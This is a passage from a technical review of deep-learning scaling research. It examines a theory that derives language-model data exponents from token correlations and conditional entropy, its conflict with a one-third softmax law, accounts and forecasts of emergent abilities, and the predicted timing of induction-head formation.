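A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about ten times as long to learn. For lazy networks, kernel theory predicts 100 times as long, and the experiments matched this. The order of learning is a real prediction, since the eigenvalues come from the data covariance and the untrained network. The power of one half is only an observation, and it fell to about 0.4 when the researchers pushed the networks further towards feature learning. Each network was trained on only one polynomial, so the experiment doesn't establish the order in which a network would learn the many patterns mixed together in a real task.

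### From token correlations to a scaling exponent

Language models also learn their own features, and Cagnetta and colleagues predict the models' data exponents from two other statistics. They study the data-limited case, in which the model is large enough and trains for long enough that only the amount of text, P tokens, limits its performance.

The first statistic is the correlation between tokens that are n positions apart. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the researchers compare how often the second follows the first at that distance with how often it would do so by chance. This gives a large table, and its largest singular value measures the strongest regularity in it. That strength falls with distance as

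n^(−β)

Estimates from P tokens contain sampling noise of about 1/√P. A model can only learn from a correlation that stands out from the noise, so the longest usable context n* is the distance at which the two are equal:

(n*)^(−β) ∝ P^(−1/2), so n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second statistic is the conditional entropy H_n, the uncertainty about the next token that remains for a perfect predictor that has seen the previous n tokens. As n grows, it approaches a limit H_∞, called the entropy rate, which plays the part of the loss floor:

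H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

If a model makes good use of every token within its usable context, its loss is about equal to the conditional entropy at n*. Substituting the first result into the second gives

L(P) − H_∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The derivation also assumes that models learn to use the context within reach faster than that context grows. Otherwise, the slower process sets the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks. They checked it on one of their transformers for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and the losses at those lengths did approach their limits faster than the overall loss fell.

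They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) = 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.265 / (2 × 0.94) = 0.141 ± 0.025 |
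| Growth of usable context with ten times the text (own calculation) | × 3.7 | × 3.4 |
| Measured exponent, first eight points (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

### Agreement with the measured curves

The researchers trained a separate model on each amount of text, took the lowest loss across several context lengths and fitted a slope to the first few points. On WikiText, the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range for all eight points. On TinyStories, they report overlap for up to 10 of the first 12. At 12 points, their printed interval still slightly overlaps the predicted range, but its middle has dropped below that range (own calculation). The estimate fell steadily from about 0.186 with five points to 0.162 with twelve. They expect some decline, because the formula stops applying when the usable context approaches the longest context the model can read.

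A simple baseline is to assume that one dataset has the same exponent as the other. With eight points from each, this guess would be off by about 0.025, while the theory was off by 0.009 on average (own calculation). The theory also correctly predicted which dataset would have the larger exponent. But two datasets are a small sample, and the WikiText prediction is so uncertain that any exponent from about 0.116 to 0.166 would have agreed with it.

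The more demanding test uses the loss at each context length separately. Let L_n be a model's average loss when it predicts a token from exactly n previous ones. The curves of L_n against P differ for different n, but the theory implies that they should coincide once P is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They did so on both datasets, and on TinyStories with the GPT-2-style models the match became visibly worse when β was set outside its error range. Rescaling the loss is partly guaranteed to work, since γ comes from the final values of the same curves. But β comes from counts of token pairs, so there is no such guarantee that rescaling P will align the curves of trained models.

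### How independent the two exponents are

β is an independent measurement in the full sense, as it requires no model at all. γ is harder to classify. Counting can't give conditional entropies for long contexts, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens already allows 67 million contexts of two tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore used trained models, as *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) also does to measure how much text depends on earlier context. They took the model trained on the largest dataset and fitted γ to the fall of L_n with n. The same model supplies the last point of the learning curve, and its overall loss is the average of its values of L_n.

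This doesn't make the agreement a circular fit, because γ describes how one model's loss changes with the length of context, whereas the data exponent describes how loss changes between models trained on different amounts of text. If the models trained on less text had had much higher losses, the learning curve would have been steeper but γ would have been the same. But the procedure isn't a forecast, because it needs the largest run before it can explain the smaller ones. The researchers report that the fitted γ stabilizes as the dataset grows, so they could have measured it on a medium-sized dataset and used that value to predict the losses of the larger runs.

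Other ways of measuring the entropies support the view that γ is a property of the text. On TinyStories, a GPT-2-style model with a different method of encoding position and a LLaMA-style model gave compatible values. Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and infini-gram, which looks up matching passages in the text and counts what follows, gave similar curves. The infini-gram check is the most valuable because it involves no gradient descent, though its counts are reliable only for short contexts. An earlier study that compressed mostly news articles character by character estimated γ at 0.23. Combined with the β of WikiText, that would predict a data exponent of 0.122, still within the stated range (own calculation).

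The theory has no free parameters in the sense that nobody adjusted a constant to match the slope of the learning curve, but the researchers did have to choose which points to use for both exponents. For TinyStories, they measured β over distances from 1 to 200 tokens. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond, and the researchers used only the first. They argue that the usable context stays below 32 tokens for the amounts of text available, and they cite as support that the learning curves for longer contexts had hardly begun to bend. The choice makes sense within the theory, but it relies partly on the learning curves that the theory is meant to predict.

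It also makes a prediction that would be a good out-of-sample test, because nobody could have inferred it from existing learning curves. With enough Wikipedia text, the usable context should exceed 32 tokens, and the data exponent should then change to the value implied by the second power law.

The estimate of γ for WikiText is based on even less evidence. The central estimate uses only three points, because only the first few values of L_n had settled. A line fitted to three points gives almost no information about its error, and the error bar comes from a fit to four. The theory then applies this exponent to contexts roughly ten times longer.

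### The missing entropy rate

Cagnetta and colleagues' full derivation, in their appendix, gives the rule for L_n − H_∞, the loss above the entropy rate, but they fitted γ to L_n itself and used L_n in the rescaled curves. They also fitted the learning curve without a floor. In effect, they set the entropy rate to zero, but real text has a positive entropy rate because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word.

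The errors from omitting the floor in both curves partly cancel. If the loss with P tokens equals the conditional entropy at n*, and n* grows as P^(1/(2β)), then on log-log axes the slope of the learning curve equals the slope of the entropy curve divided by 2β, whatever shape the entropy curve has. The formula can therefore relate the two slopes correctly over the range where both were measured. But those slopes are specific to that range and should flatten as the loss approaches its floor. A missing floor would produce the steady decline on TinyStories, but so would the limited context length.

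*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits how language models' losses fall with longer context, allowing for a non-zero limit. It reports excellent fits with a few exceptions, including Wikipedia, where the curve bends more sharply than the theory predicts, and Qwen and Llama models, whose losses fall faster at first. Both exceptions are reasons to be careful about extrapolating from a short stretch of the curve.

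### The LLaMA result and the limit to short contexts

One discrepancy is more serious than the paper suggests. For the LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, the curves for different context lengths lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, while the counts gave 0.88 ± 0.06. β is supposed to be a property of the text, so it shouldn't depend on which model is trained on it. Cagnetta and colleagues respond that the model's overall learning curve still agrees with the predicted exponent, and leave the discrepancy for later work. However, a β of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.185 (own calculation), so for this model the two tests of the theory support different values of β. The researchers judged the alignment by eye, and a numerical score would show how large the conflict is.

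All the evidence comes from short contexts. With the most text available, the usable context was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences at most. At the TinyStories value of β, lengthening it tenfold would take nearly 60 times as much text (own calculation), and most stories in that dataset end within 200 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues ask whether the idea of a growing usable context still makes sense for models that train on trillions of tokens and process more than 100,000 at a time.

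No other group appears to have tested the formula on a different corpus or at a larger scale. The closest work, *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026), derives how loss falls with the width of a simple model that predicts each token from the one before. Its formula uses word frequencies, and its curves closely match experiments on a smaller WikiText dataset and on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. This supports the broader idea that text statistics can determine a scaling curve, but it doesn't test whether usable context grows with data.

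### Data-dependent exponents or a universal third

Liu and Gore trace a universal exponent of one third to softmax, which conflicts with the exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 that depend on the text. To reconcile the two theories, they propose that data-dependent exponents apply early in training and one third applies later, when predictions are peaked.

The two theories also concern different kinds of training. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the one-third law, stresses that the law applies to training time, not dataset size, and assumes that every step uses new text. Cagnetta and colleagues reused each dataset, usually for 8 to 20 passes, and chose the settings that gave the lowest validation loss. Their exponent describes the best result obtainable from a fixed amount of text, however long training takes.

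That difference doesn't remove the conflict. A single pass through some text can't reach a lower loss than the best possible training on the same text. If the best achievable loss approaches its floor as P^(−0.185), a single-pass run can't keep approaching the same floor as P^(−1/3), because its loss would eventually fall below the best achievable loss. When two limits apply at once, the one that shrinks more slowly should eventually determine the loss. The data-dependent exponent would then appear late in training, the reverse of the order Liu and Gore propose.

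Part of the gap may come from how the groups fit their curves. Liu and colleagues subtract a fitted constant from the loss, while the language-statistics slopes come from the total loss, including its floor. If half of a model's loss is floor and the rest falls with an exponent of one third, the total falls with a slope of about 0.167, between the two values measured from text (own calculation). But the slope of such a curve would shrink from about 0.23 to 0.11 over a hundredfold increase in data centred on that point. The WikiText estimates didn't fall as more points were added, so a missing floor probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The constants that Liu and colleagues subtract could also hide a slowly falling term, because they fit a separate constant for each model and such a term would look much like a constant over a limited range.

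The evidence for an exponent of one third is also incomplete. In the solvable version of the theory, the loss falls because the spread of the model's scores keeps growing. In the Pythia models, that spread stopped growing partway through training, but the loss continued to follow the one-third law. Liu and colleagues attribute the later fall in the loss to changes in the direction of the weights, and say their solution doesn't explain why these changes should give the same exponent. However, they also found an exponent of one third in simplified models even when the data had a power-law structure, which suggests that the data alone doesn't determine the exponent. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax functions inside a transformer's attention layers. If that is right, peaked attention alone could produce the one-third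 law.

Researchers can check whether the language-statistics experiments took place in the early stage. Liu and colleagues convert the uncertainty of a model's predictions into an equivalent spread of scores and compare it with a boundary of √(2 ln V), where V is the vocabulary size. For ordinary text, they estimate a spread of at least 6.87, compared with a boundary of 4.55. For the vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the boundary would be about 4.2 (own calculation). If the TinyStories and WikiText models were already well above it, the proposed reconciliation would fail.

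### An experiment that would decide

The clearest test would use artificial text. Researchers have already built artificial languages in which they can set β and γ separately, and with such a language they could also calculate the entropy rate exactly, so nobody would have to fit a floor. They would need one language with a predicted data exponent well below one third and another well above it, both with sharply peaked next-token probabilities. They would then train large models for a single pass, with the same batch size and constant learning rate throughout, and measure how fast the loss approaches the known floor:

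| Predicted data exponent | If only the text's statistics matter | If only training time matters | If both limit the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A second set of runs with repeated passes would distinguish between the two limits. If softmax slowed the single-pass models, then for the language with an exponent of 0.60, the loss should fall faster with P when the text is repeated than in a single pass.

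On real text, a comparison that needs less compute would keep the number of training steps fixed and change only how much of the text is new. Liu and Gore argue that pre-training is limited by steps and not by data, so ten passes over a tenth of the text should do nearly as well as one pass over all of it, provided the smaller set is varied enough. Under the language-statistics theory, the best achievable loss above the floor should be about 50% higher with a tenth of the text, if the TinyStories exponent applies (own calculation). In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, extra text kept lowering the loss even after they had tuned the number of passes, so new data mattered at that scale. Running the fixed-step comparison with billions of tokens would show whether new data still matters in runs closer to those that Liu and Gore analysed.

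## Emergent abilities: thresholds, metrics and forecasts

A developer who can forecast a model's loss may still not know what the model will be able to do. In an example from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, although overall test loss falls smoothly with size.

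### Thresholds read from the loss curve

The best-known threshold theory of such jumps replaces model size with pretraining loss, the average loss on the text a model trains on. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks as training went on. On eight tasks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems), all three models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. They write this as

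score above chance = f(L) if L < η, otherwise 0

where L is the loss and η is the threshold.

The researchers read the loss threshold η off the curves it is meant to explain. If the scores had started to rise at a loss of 2.0, η would have been 2.0. They also define an ability as emergent if models lack it above some loss and have it below that loss, so a threshold is part of the definition. Saying that the models learned to answer exam questions because their loss fell below 2.2 is therefore circular.

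The same data allow a better test. The scores of all three models lay on a single curve, so η estimated from the smallest model could have been used to predict when the largest would start to improve. A threshold taken from MMLU would also have worked for the other three tasks, even though they differ in language and answer format. But the theory provides no way to predict which tasks have a threshold. Scores on RACE, another set of multiple-choice exam questions, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that RACE is easier, but testing this would require a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on when scores begin to rise.

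### Carrying a threshold to other models

A stricter test applies the threshold from one family of models to another. In published curves for four LLaMA models, Du and colleagues found that most points from models of different sizes again lay on one curve. This supports loss as a predictor of scores within a family, but it doesn't test the threshold of 2.2, because the six available tasks covered question answering and commonsense reasoning and included none of the four tasks with a threshold. LLaMA's training text also contained no Chinese documents, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses measured on different texts aren't directly comparable. They suggest measuring every model's loss on the same public text.

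Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, made such a comparison with OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, two series of models that differ only in their training data. When loss was measured on the same held-out web text, V2 began to improve on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, at a higher loss than V1, so a threshold taken from V1 would have been wrong for V2.

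Other results also suggest that whether a threshold carries over depends on the training data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that changing the training data changed how losses on different texts and tasks relate to each other, while changing the model size, the tokeniser or even the architecture, from a transformer to Mamba, had little effect. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on this when they compare designs on small models, assuming that equal loss means equal ability as long as the training data stay the same.

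Without that condition, models with equal losses can differ greatly in ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training Llama 2 on Basque, either alone or mixed with 20% English. The two versions predicted Basque text almost equally well, but the one trained with English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never improved sharply. Training without English had almost destroyed the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Seven versions of one language model, each trained on a different encoding of protein structures, finished with losses on general text within 0.003 of each other, but their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ranged from 72.6%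 to 76.3%.

A theory could also derive the threshold. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical share, the models learned almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues explain this as a model spending its limited capacity where it lowers the loss most. They derive a critical frequency for the facts proportional to

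1 / M^(α+1)

where M is model size and α is the scaling exponent for web text. If α is 0.35, doubling the model should lower the critical frequency by a factor of about 2.5 (own calculation). Researchers can measure α without looking at the biographies, so this prediction could fail.

### Scores that need every token right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from the metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it scores p¹⁰. Steady progress in p then produces a sudden rise in the score:

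| Probability per token, p | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Whole answer right, independent errors | Whole answer right, errors always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The last column shows how much the result depends on token errors being independent. If each of a model's answers has either every token right or every token wrong, the score equals p and the metric creates no jump. Errors in real answers are probably partly correlated, since one missed carry in a sum can make several digits wrong.

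Researchers could easily make this account circular by estimating its key quantity, p, from the scores it is meant to explain. If each addition answer has three digits, the formula turns the scores of 1%, 8% and 80% into probabilities of 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93 per digit (own calculation). These rise less abruptly, but they don't test the account, because any set of scores can be converted this way. To test it, researchers have to measure p digit by digit and then compare p³ with the score for whole answers. They could also measure p on short answers and use it to forecast scores on longer ones. To get half the answers right, a model needs a p of 0.87 for five-token answers, 0.93 for ten and 0.97 for twenty (own calculation).

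Schaeffer and colleagues tested the account on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens of each answer needed correcting, performance improved more smoothly with size. With more test questions, they could also detect that small models' accuracy was above zero. Most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, showed no emergence. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable metric.

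### Replies to the metric account

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the answer is 9724 and the model writes 2724, only one token is wrong but the error is 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found a related problem in a word-unscrambling task, where the count of wrong tokens barely separated easy questions from hard ones and correlated little with fully correct answers. A smooth curve in such a metric is easy to extrapolate but may be a poor guide to the ability people care about.

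Berti and colleagues also criticise the BIG-Bench analysis's test for emergence, which requires the gap between the best and worst scores to be more than 100 times the median gap between successive models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would give a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

Some jumps remain under smoother metrics. Du and colleagues repeated their MMLU test using the probability of the correct option, which still began to rise at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved before that threshold, but only to 0.75, the value for giving all four options equal probability. Snell and colleagues also saw a jump on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a continuous metric. These results rule out the strongest form of the metric account for those tasks, though they don't show what changed inside the models.

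*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a third explanation, in which chance plays a large part. The study trained many small transformers with different seeds to count and add, then tested them on longer inputs than those in training. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained when performance was scored on a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, the probability of success rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trains one model per size can therefore see a sharp jump or a gentle rise depending on the seeds, and any critical size estimated from that curve is partly a result of chance.

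Pooling many models can have the reverse effect and hide a real jump. Sun and Wang, also discussed in the survey, analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But if model families gain an ability at different sizes, averaging their scores will produce a smooth curve even if every family has a jump.

### The wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

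The metric account suggests that a continuous score should be easier to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that a continuous score isn't enough to make performance on multiple-choice tests easy to forecast. They traced the calculation of scores step by step for five model families and 12 benchmarks.

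The calculation of multiple-choice accuracy starts with the probability that a model gives the correct option out of everything it could write. It then divides this by the total probability of the listed options, and records only whether the correct option has the highest share. On a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, training compute and the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the division, the correlation was that high for only about 40%. The correlation was weaker still for accuracy, and using the Brier score instead couldn't restore what was lost in the division.

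The division makes the result depend on the wrong options too. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them has 0.6, it answers wrongly. The correct option has the same probability in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that probability wouldn't be enough to predict whether the model answers correctly. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the answer to one question without an offsetting change on another.

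Forecasters therefore also need the probability of each wrong option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that this probability tends to rise with the correct option's, but could vary by several orders of magnitude when the correct option's probability was the same. They leave open whether anyone can extrapolate it accurately.

### Finetuning small models to forecast larger ones

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast an ability while every available model was still guessing. They used finetuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A finetuned model starts to do better than chance at a higher pretraining loss than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt, and more finetuning data moves this point further. The researchers finetuned small models on different amounts of data and fitted

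E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of finetuning examples, and k, a and C are fitted constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in a prompt to estimate where larger models would succeed without finetuning.

Unlike a threshold read off the large models' scores, this estimate uses only small ones. Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the measured loss. They then removed the later copies of the small model to see how early the method worked:

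| Task | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These are the earliest successful forecasts. Forecasts from less capable models failed, and on GSM8K one forecast narrowly failed even though an earlier one had succeeded.

A tolerance of 0.1 is generous, because on the refitted Chinchilla curve, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens differ in loss by only about 0.06 (own calculation). The ability generally appeared between the last copies of these two models, so guessing that it would appear just after the last small model might also have passed the first test. The comparison is rough because the training texts differ. The forecasts made with less compute are harder to match with such a guess. The researchers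 also used the four tasks to help justify the formula, by checking whether it or an ordinary power law gave better forecasts on them, so new tasks would be a cleaner test.

The method correctly predicted that OpenLLaMA V2 would improve on MMLU before V1 did, using only the small models from each series. For APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the largest LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero, it predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Testing that forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data.

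### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Once models do better than chance, forecasters can fit a curve to the scores themselves. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) closely followed a simple relationship with loss. On the others, scores fell with scale, reversed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. Measuring the loss on different text could even reverse which training data looked better. This study shared ten tasks with another, and three of them scaled differently in the two studies. CommonsenseQA, for example, had a clean curve in one and a curve that changed direction in the other.

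*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is more optimistic. It fits accuracy directly to the training budget instead of predicting the loss first, and extends the fit to different ratios of training text to model size and to repeated attempts at programming problems. This avoids combining the errors of two forecasts, but fitting closely to models that have already been trained is still calibration.

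Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods by hiding later models and forecasting them from earlier ones. They used 38 models and six benchmarks. Some methods forecast scores directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first forecast a general measure of ability, either the model's Elo rating (based on people's preferences between pairs of answers) or a combined score from several benchmarks. The typical errors for the leading models, in percentage points, were:

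| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A combined score could easily make such a test circular by including the benchmark being forecast. When Pimpale and colleagues tested how well the score predicts a benchmark, they left that benchmark out and used only data available at the time. Their best method reduced error by about a third compared with direct forecasts from release date. That advantage may be slightly inflated, since they picked the best of six methods on few models.

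They then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast the performance of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They predicted that in January 2026 simple agents would solve 54% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and the best agents would solve 87%. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, they predicted 55% and 66%. These forecasts can be proved wrong because each gives a date and a score. But the researchers had validated the method on question-answering and reasoning tests, not on agents, and it did not account for the gains that models were starting to make by using more compute on each problem.

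Berti and colleagues describe another approach, the U-shaped scaling study, which fits easy and hard questions separately. As models grow, scores on hard questions fall and then rise, while scores on easy questions rise, dip and rise again. The two patterns can cancel out until both start to improve, and then the total score jumps. Separate fits gave better forecasts than a single S-shaped curve fitted to the total. However, the method uses past results to decide which questions are hard and where the threshold lies, so forecasters would need another source for both on a new test.

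### Forecasting when a single network will gain an ability

The most carefully controlled forecasts concern small networks and a single ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace, a network with this ability will predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". Transformers do this with induction heads, components that find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. These depend on previous-token heads, which look back one position and usually form first.

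Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. An alarm went off when the score of a network's strongest previous-token head reached 0.10. The ability counted as present once repetition lowered the network's loss by at least 2 at two measurements in a row. It appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training steps needed to gain it. The networks gained the ability in nearly the same order as their alarms went off (rank correlation 0.977).

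Training loss gave the same rank correlation, using the best possible loss threshold, which Howe chose after seeing the results. But it crossed that threshold only 50 steps before the ability appeared, so the correlation alone couldn't show whether a signal gave useful warning or just detected the jump as it happened.

Howe used the first 15 seeds to calibrate a forecast interval 300 steps wide and tested it on the other 15. Three preregistered tests followed, each with the rule fixed before the runs existed:

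| Test | What changed | Forecast interval | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Seed only | About 975 steps after the alarm, 300 steps wide | 15/15 |
| First preregistered test | Wider network and less repetition in the text | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10/10 |
| Second preregistered test | A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9/10 |
| Third preregistered test | Learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5/5 |

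Without the alarm, a baseline would have to predict the same interval for every seed. In the original 30 runs, 300 steps cover only about a sixth of the range of outcomes (own calculation), so the alarm adds information. The alarm comes from the same network as the outcome but precedes it.

### Controls that made the rule fail

To check for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that couldn't gain the ability. Ten were trained on text without repetition, where induction doesn't help, and five had only one layer, which is too few for induction. The rule raised no alarm for any of them. Howe had wrongly expected the networks trained without repetition to form previous-token heads anyway. In this simple language, a network could predict the next token without such a head.

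Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction. The simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten networks that couldn't learn induction. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required a small improvement in copying at the same measurement as the head's signal. In ten networks that could learn induction, this combined rule raised the alarm a median of 1,900 steps before the ability emerged, and the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the networks acquired it.

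The wait of about 975 steps also did not stay fixed. Halving the learning rate multiplied it by 2.27, and halving the batch size (the number of examples per step) multiplied it by 2.35. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the ability, however long that took. Howe drew this proportion from those same runs, so it needed the third preregistered test before it could count as a forecast.

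The third test was easier than the first two in one respect, because the new interval is wide. For an alarm at step 5,400, it runs from about step 6,000 to 7,340, which is more than three quarters of the range among the original 30 seeds (own calculation). The test's success mainly shows that the rule can adjust to a new learning rate. With only five runs, the true success rate could be as low as 55% (own calculation, at 95% confidence).

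Howe reports other failures. In public Pythia models, both the precursor and the loss gave more warning than predicted. Defining emergence as reaching half of a run's highest score failed when one run scored unusually high late in training. In a separate study of 466 grokking runs, forecasts based on the weight norm lost all their lead time when interventions such as norm clamping separated the norm from the outcome. A different signal had given a median warning of 34,200 steps, but it failed its preregistered confirmation because it was largely detecting which intervention Howe had applied.

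These records make the successes more credible, though Howe kept the preregistrations in a public code repository rather than with an independent registry. The forecasts also cover only one ability, with a known precursor, in small networks. In Pythia and two generations of OLMo models, the precursor again came before induction. But the five Pythia series Howe examined all gained the ability at about the same point, so they couldn't be used to test whether the method predicts differences between seeds.

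### Why a precursor need not be an explanation

The previous-token head can be a good predictor of when induction appears without causing it, since anything that makes a seed learn quickly could make both appear earlier. The equally strong correlation with training loss is consistent with this possibility. In Howe's second kind of language, the head formed even in networks that could never learn induction, so its presence isn't enough to produce the ability.

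There are good independent reasons to think that induction heads use previous-token heads, but the forecasts don't test that. To test it, researchers would have to delay the precursor, for example by suppressing the previous-token head for 1,000 steps, and see whether induction is delayed by a similar amount. They would still have to explain why the alarm comes 84% of the way through. Howe suggests that different patterns compete for the network's updates, but presents this only as a hypothesis.

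A change inside a network can also come long before an ability without helping to predict when that ability will arrive. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked how many independent directions a network's internal signals use. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, this number fell and partly recovered about 49,000 steps before the model gained one difficult ability. But on seven standard benchmarks, the number reached its lowest point within the first few hundred steps at every model size. An event that always happens early will come long before any ability that arrives late.

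### Timing predicted from training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, forecast the same ability without measuring anything inside the network. Their formula for the number of training steps before induction heads appear is

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the batch size and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each example. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, it gives about 2,800 steps (own calculation). Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986, for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

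Researchers choose the batch size B and context size C before training, so these inputs are independent of the outcome. The three constants come from a regression on observed emergence points, which makes the formula a calibration. The natural next test is to keep these constants fixed and apply the formula to new combinations of B and C. Aoyama and colleagues trained two more seeds for six combinations, but refitted the formula for each seed.

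The formula's predictions can have sizeable errors despite a high correlation over such a wide range. Pythia used batches of 1,024 examples with 2,048 tokens each, for which the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens (own calculation). Howe found that induction was still absent in Pythia at 1.07 billion tokens and present at about 2.1 billion. Part of the gap arises because Aoyama and colleagues mark the point where the induction score starts to rise, while Howe marks the point where the ability is clearly present.

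Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives all 30 of Howe's original networks the same forecast, so it can't explain why one took 5,650 steps and another 7,400. Howe's alarm can distinguish them, but only after most of the training needed. Howe's results also provide a check on the formula, which implies that halving the batch size should multiply the number of steps by about 1.3. If the alarm still comes about 84% of the way through, the 2.35-fold longer wait that Howe measured means that the total number of steps roughly doubled (own calculations). Howe used an artificial language and Aoyama and colleagues fitted their constants to natural text, so the exponent for batch size may depend on the data.

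## How common circular fitting is, and how the cases compare

Nobody appears to have counted how often deep learning theories take their key quantity from the outcome they predict. Counting would be slow because it would require tracing where the numbers in each paper came from, and many papers don't give enough detail. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of scaling-law papers, which looked at whether researchers had checked their fitted curves and whether their training runs could determine the constants at all.

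### Surveys of scaling-law papers

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on how models improve with scale. Of these, 45 fitted a formula, but only 28 described how they fitted it. Analysis code was available for 19 papers, which the survey reports as 19 of 42 in its text but out of all 51 in its summary table. Most papers that reported how many data points they used to fit a formula had used fewer than 50, and the smallest number was four.

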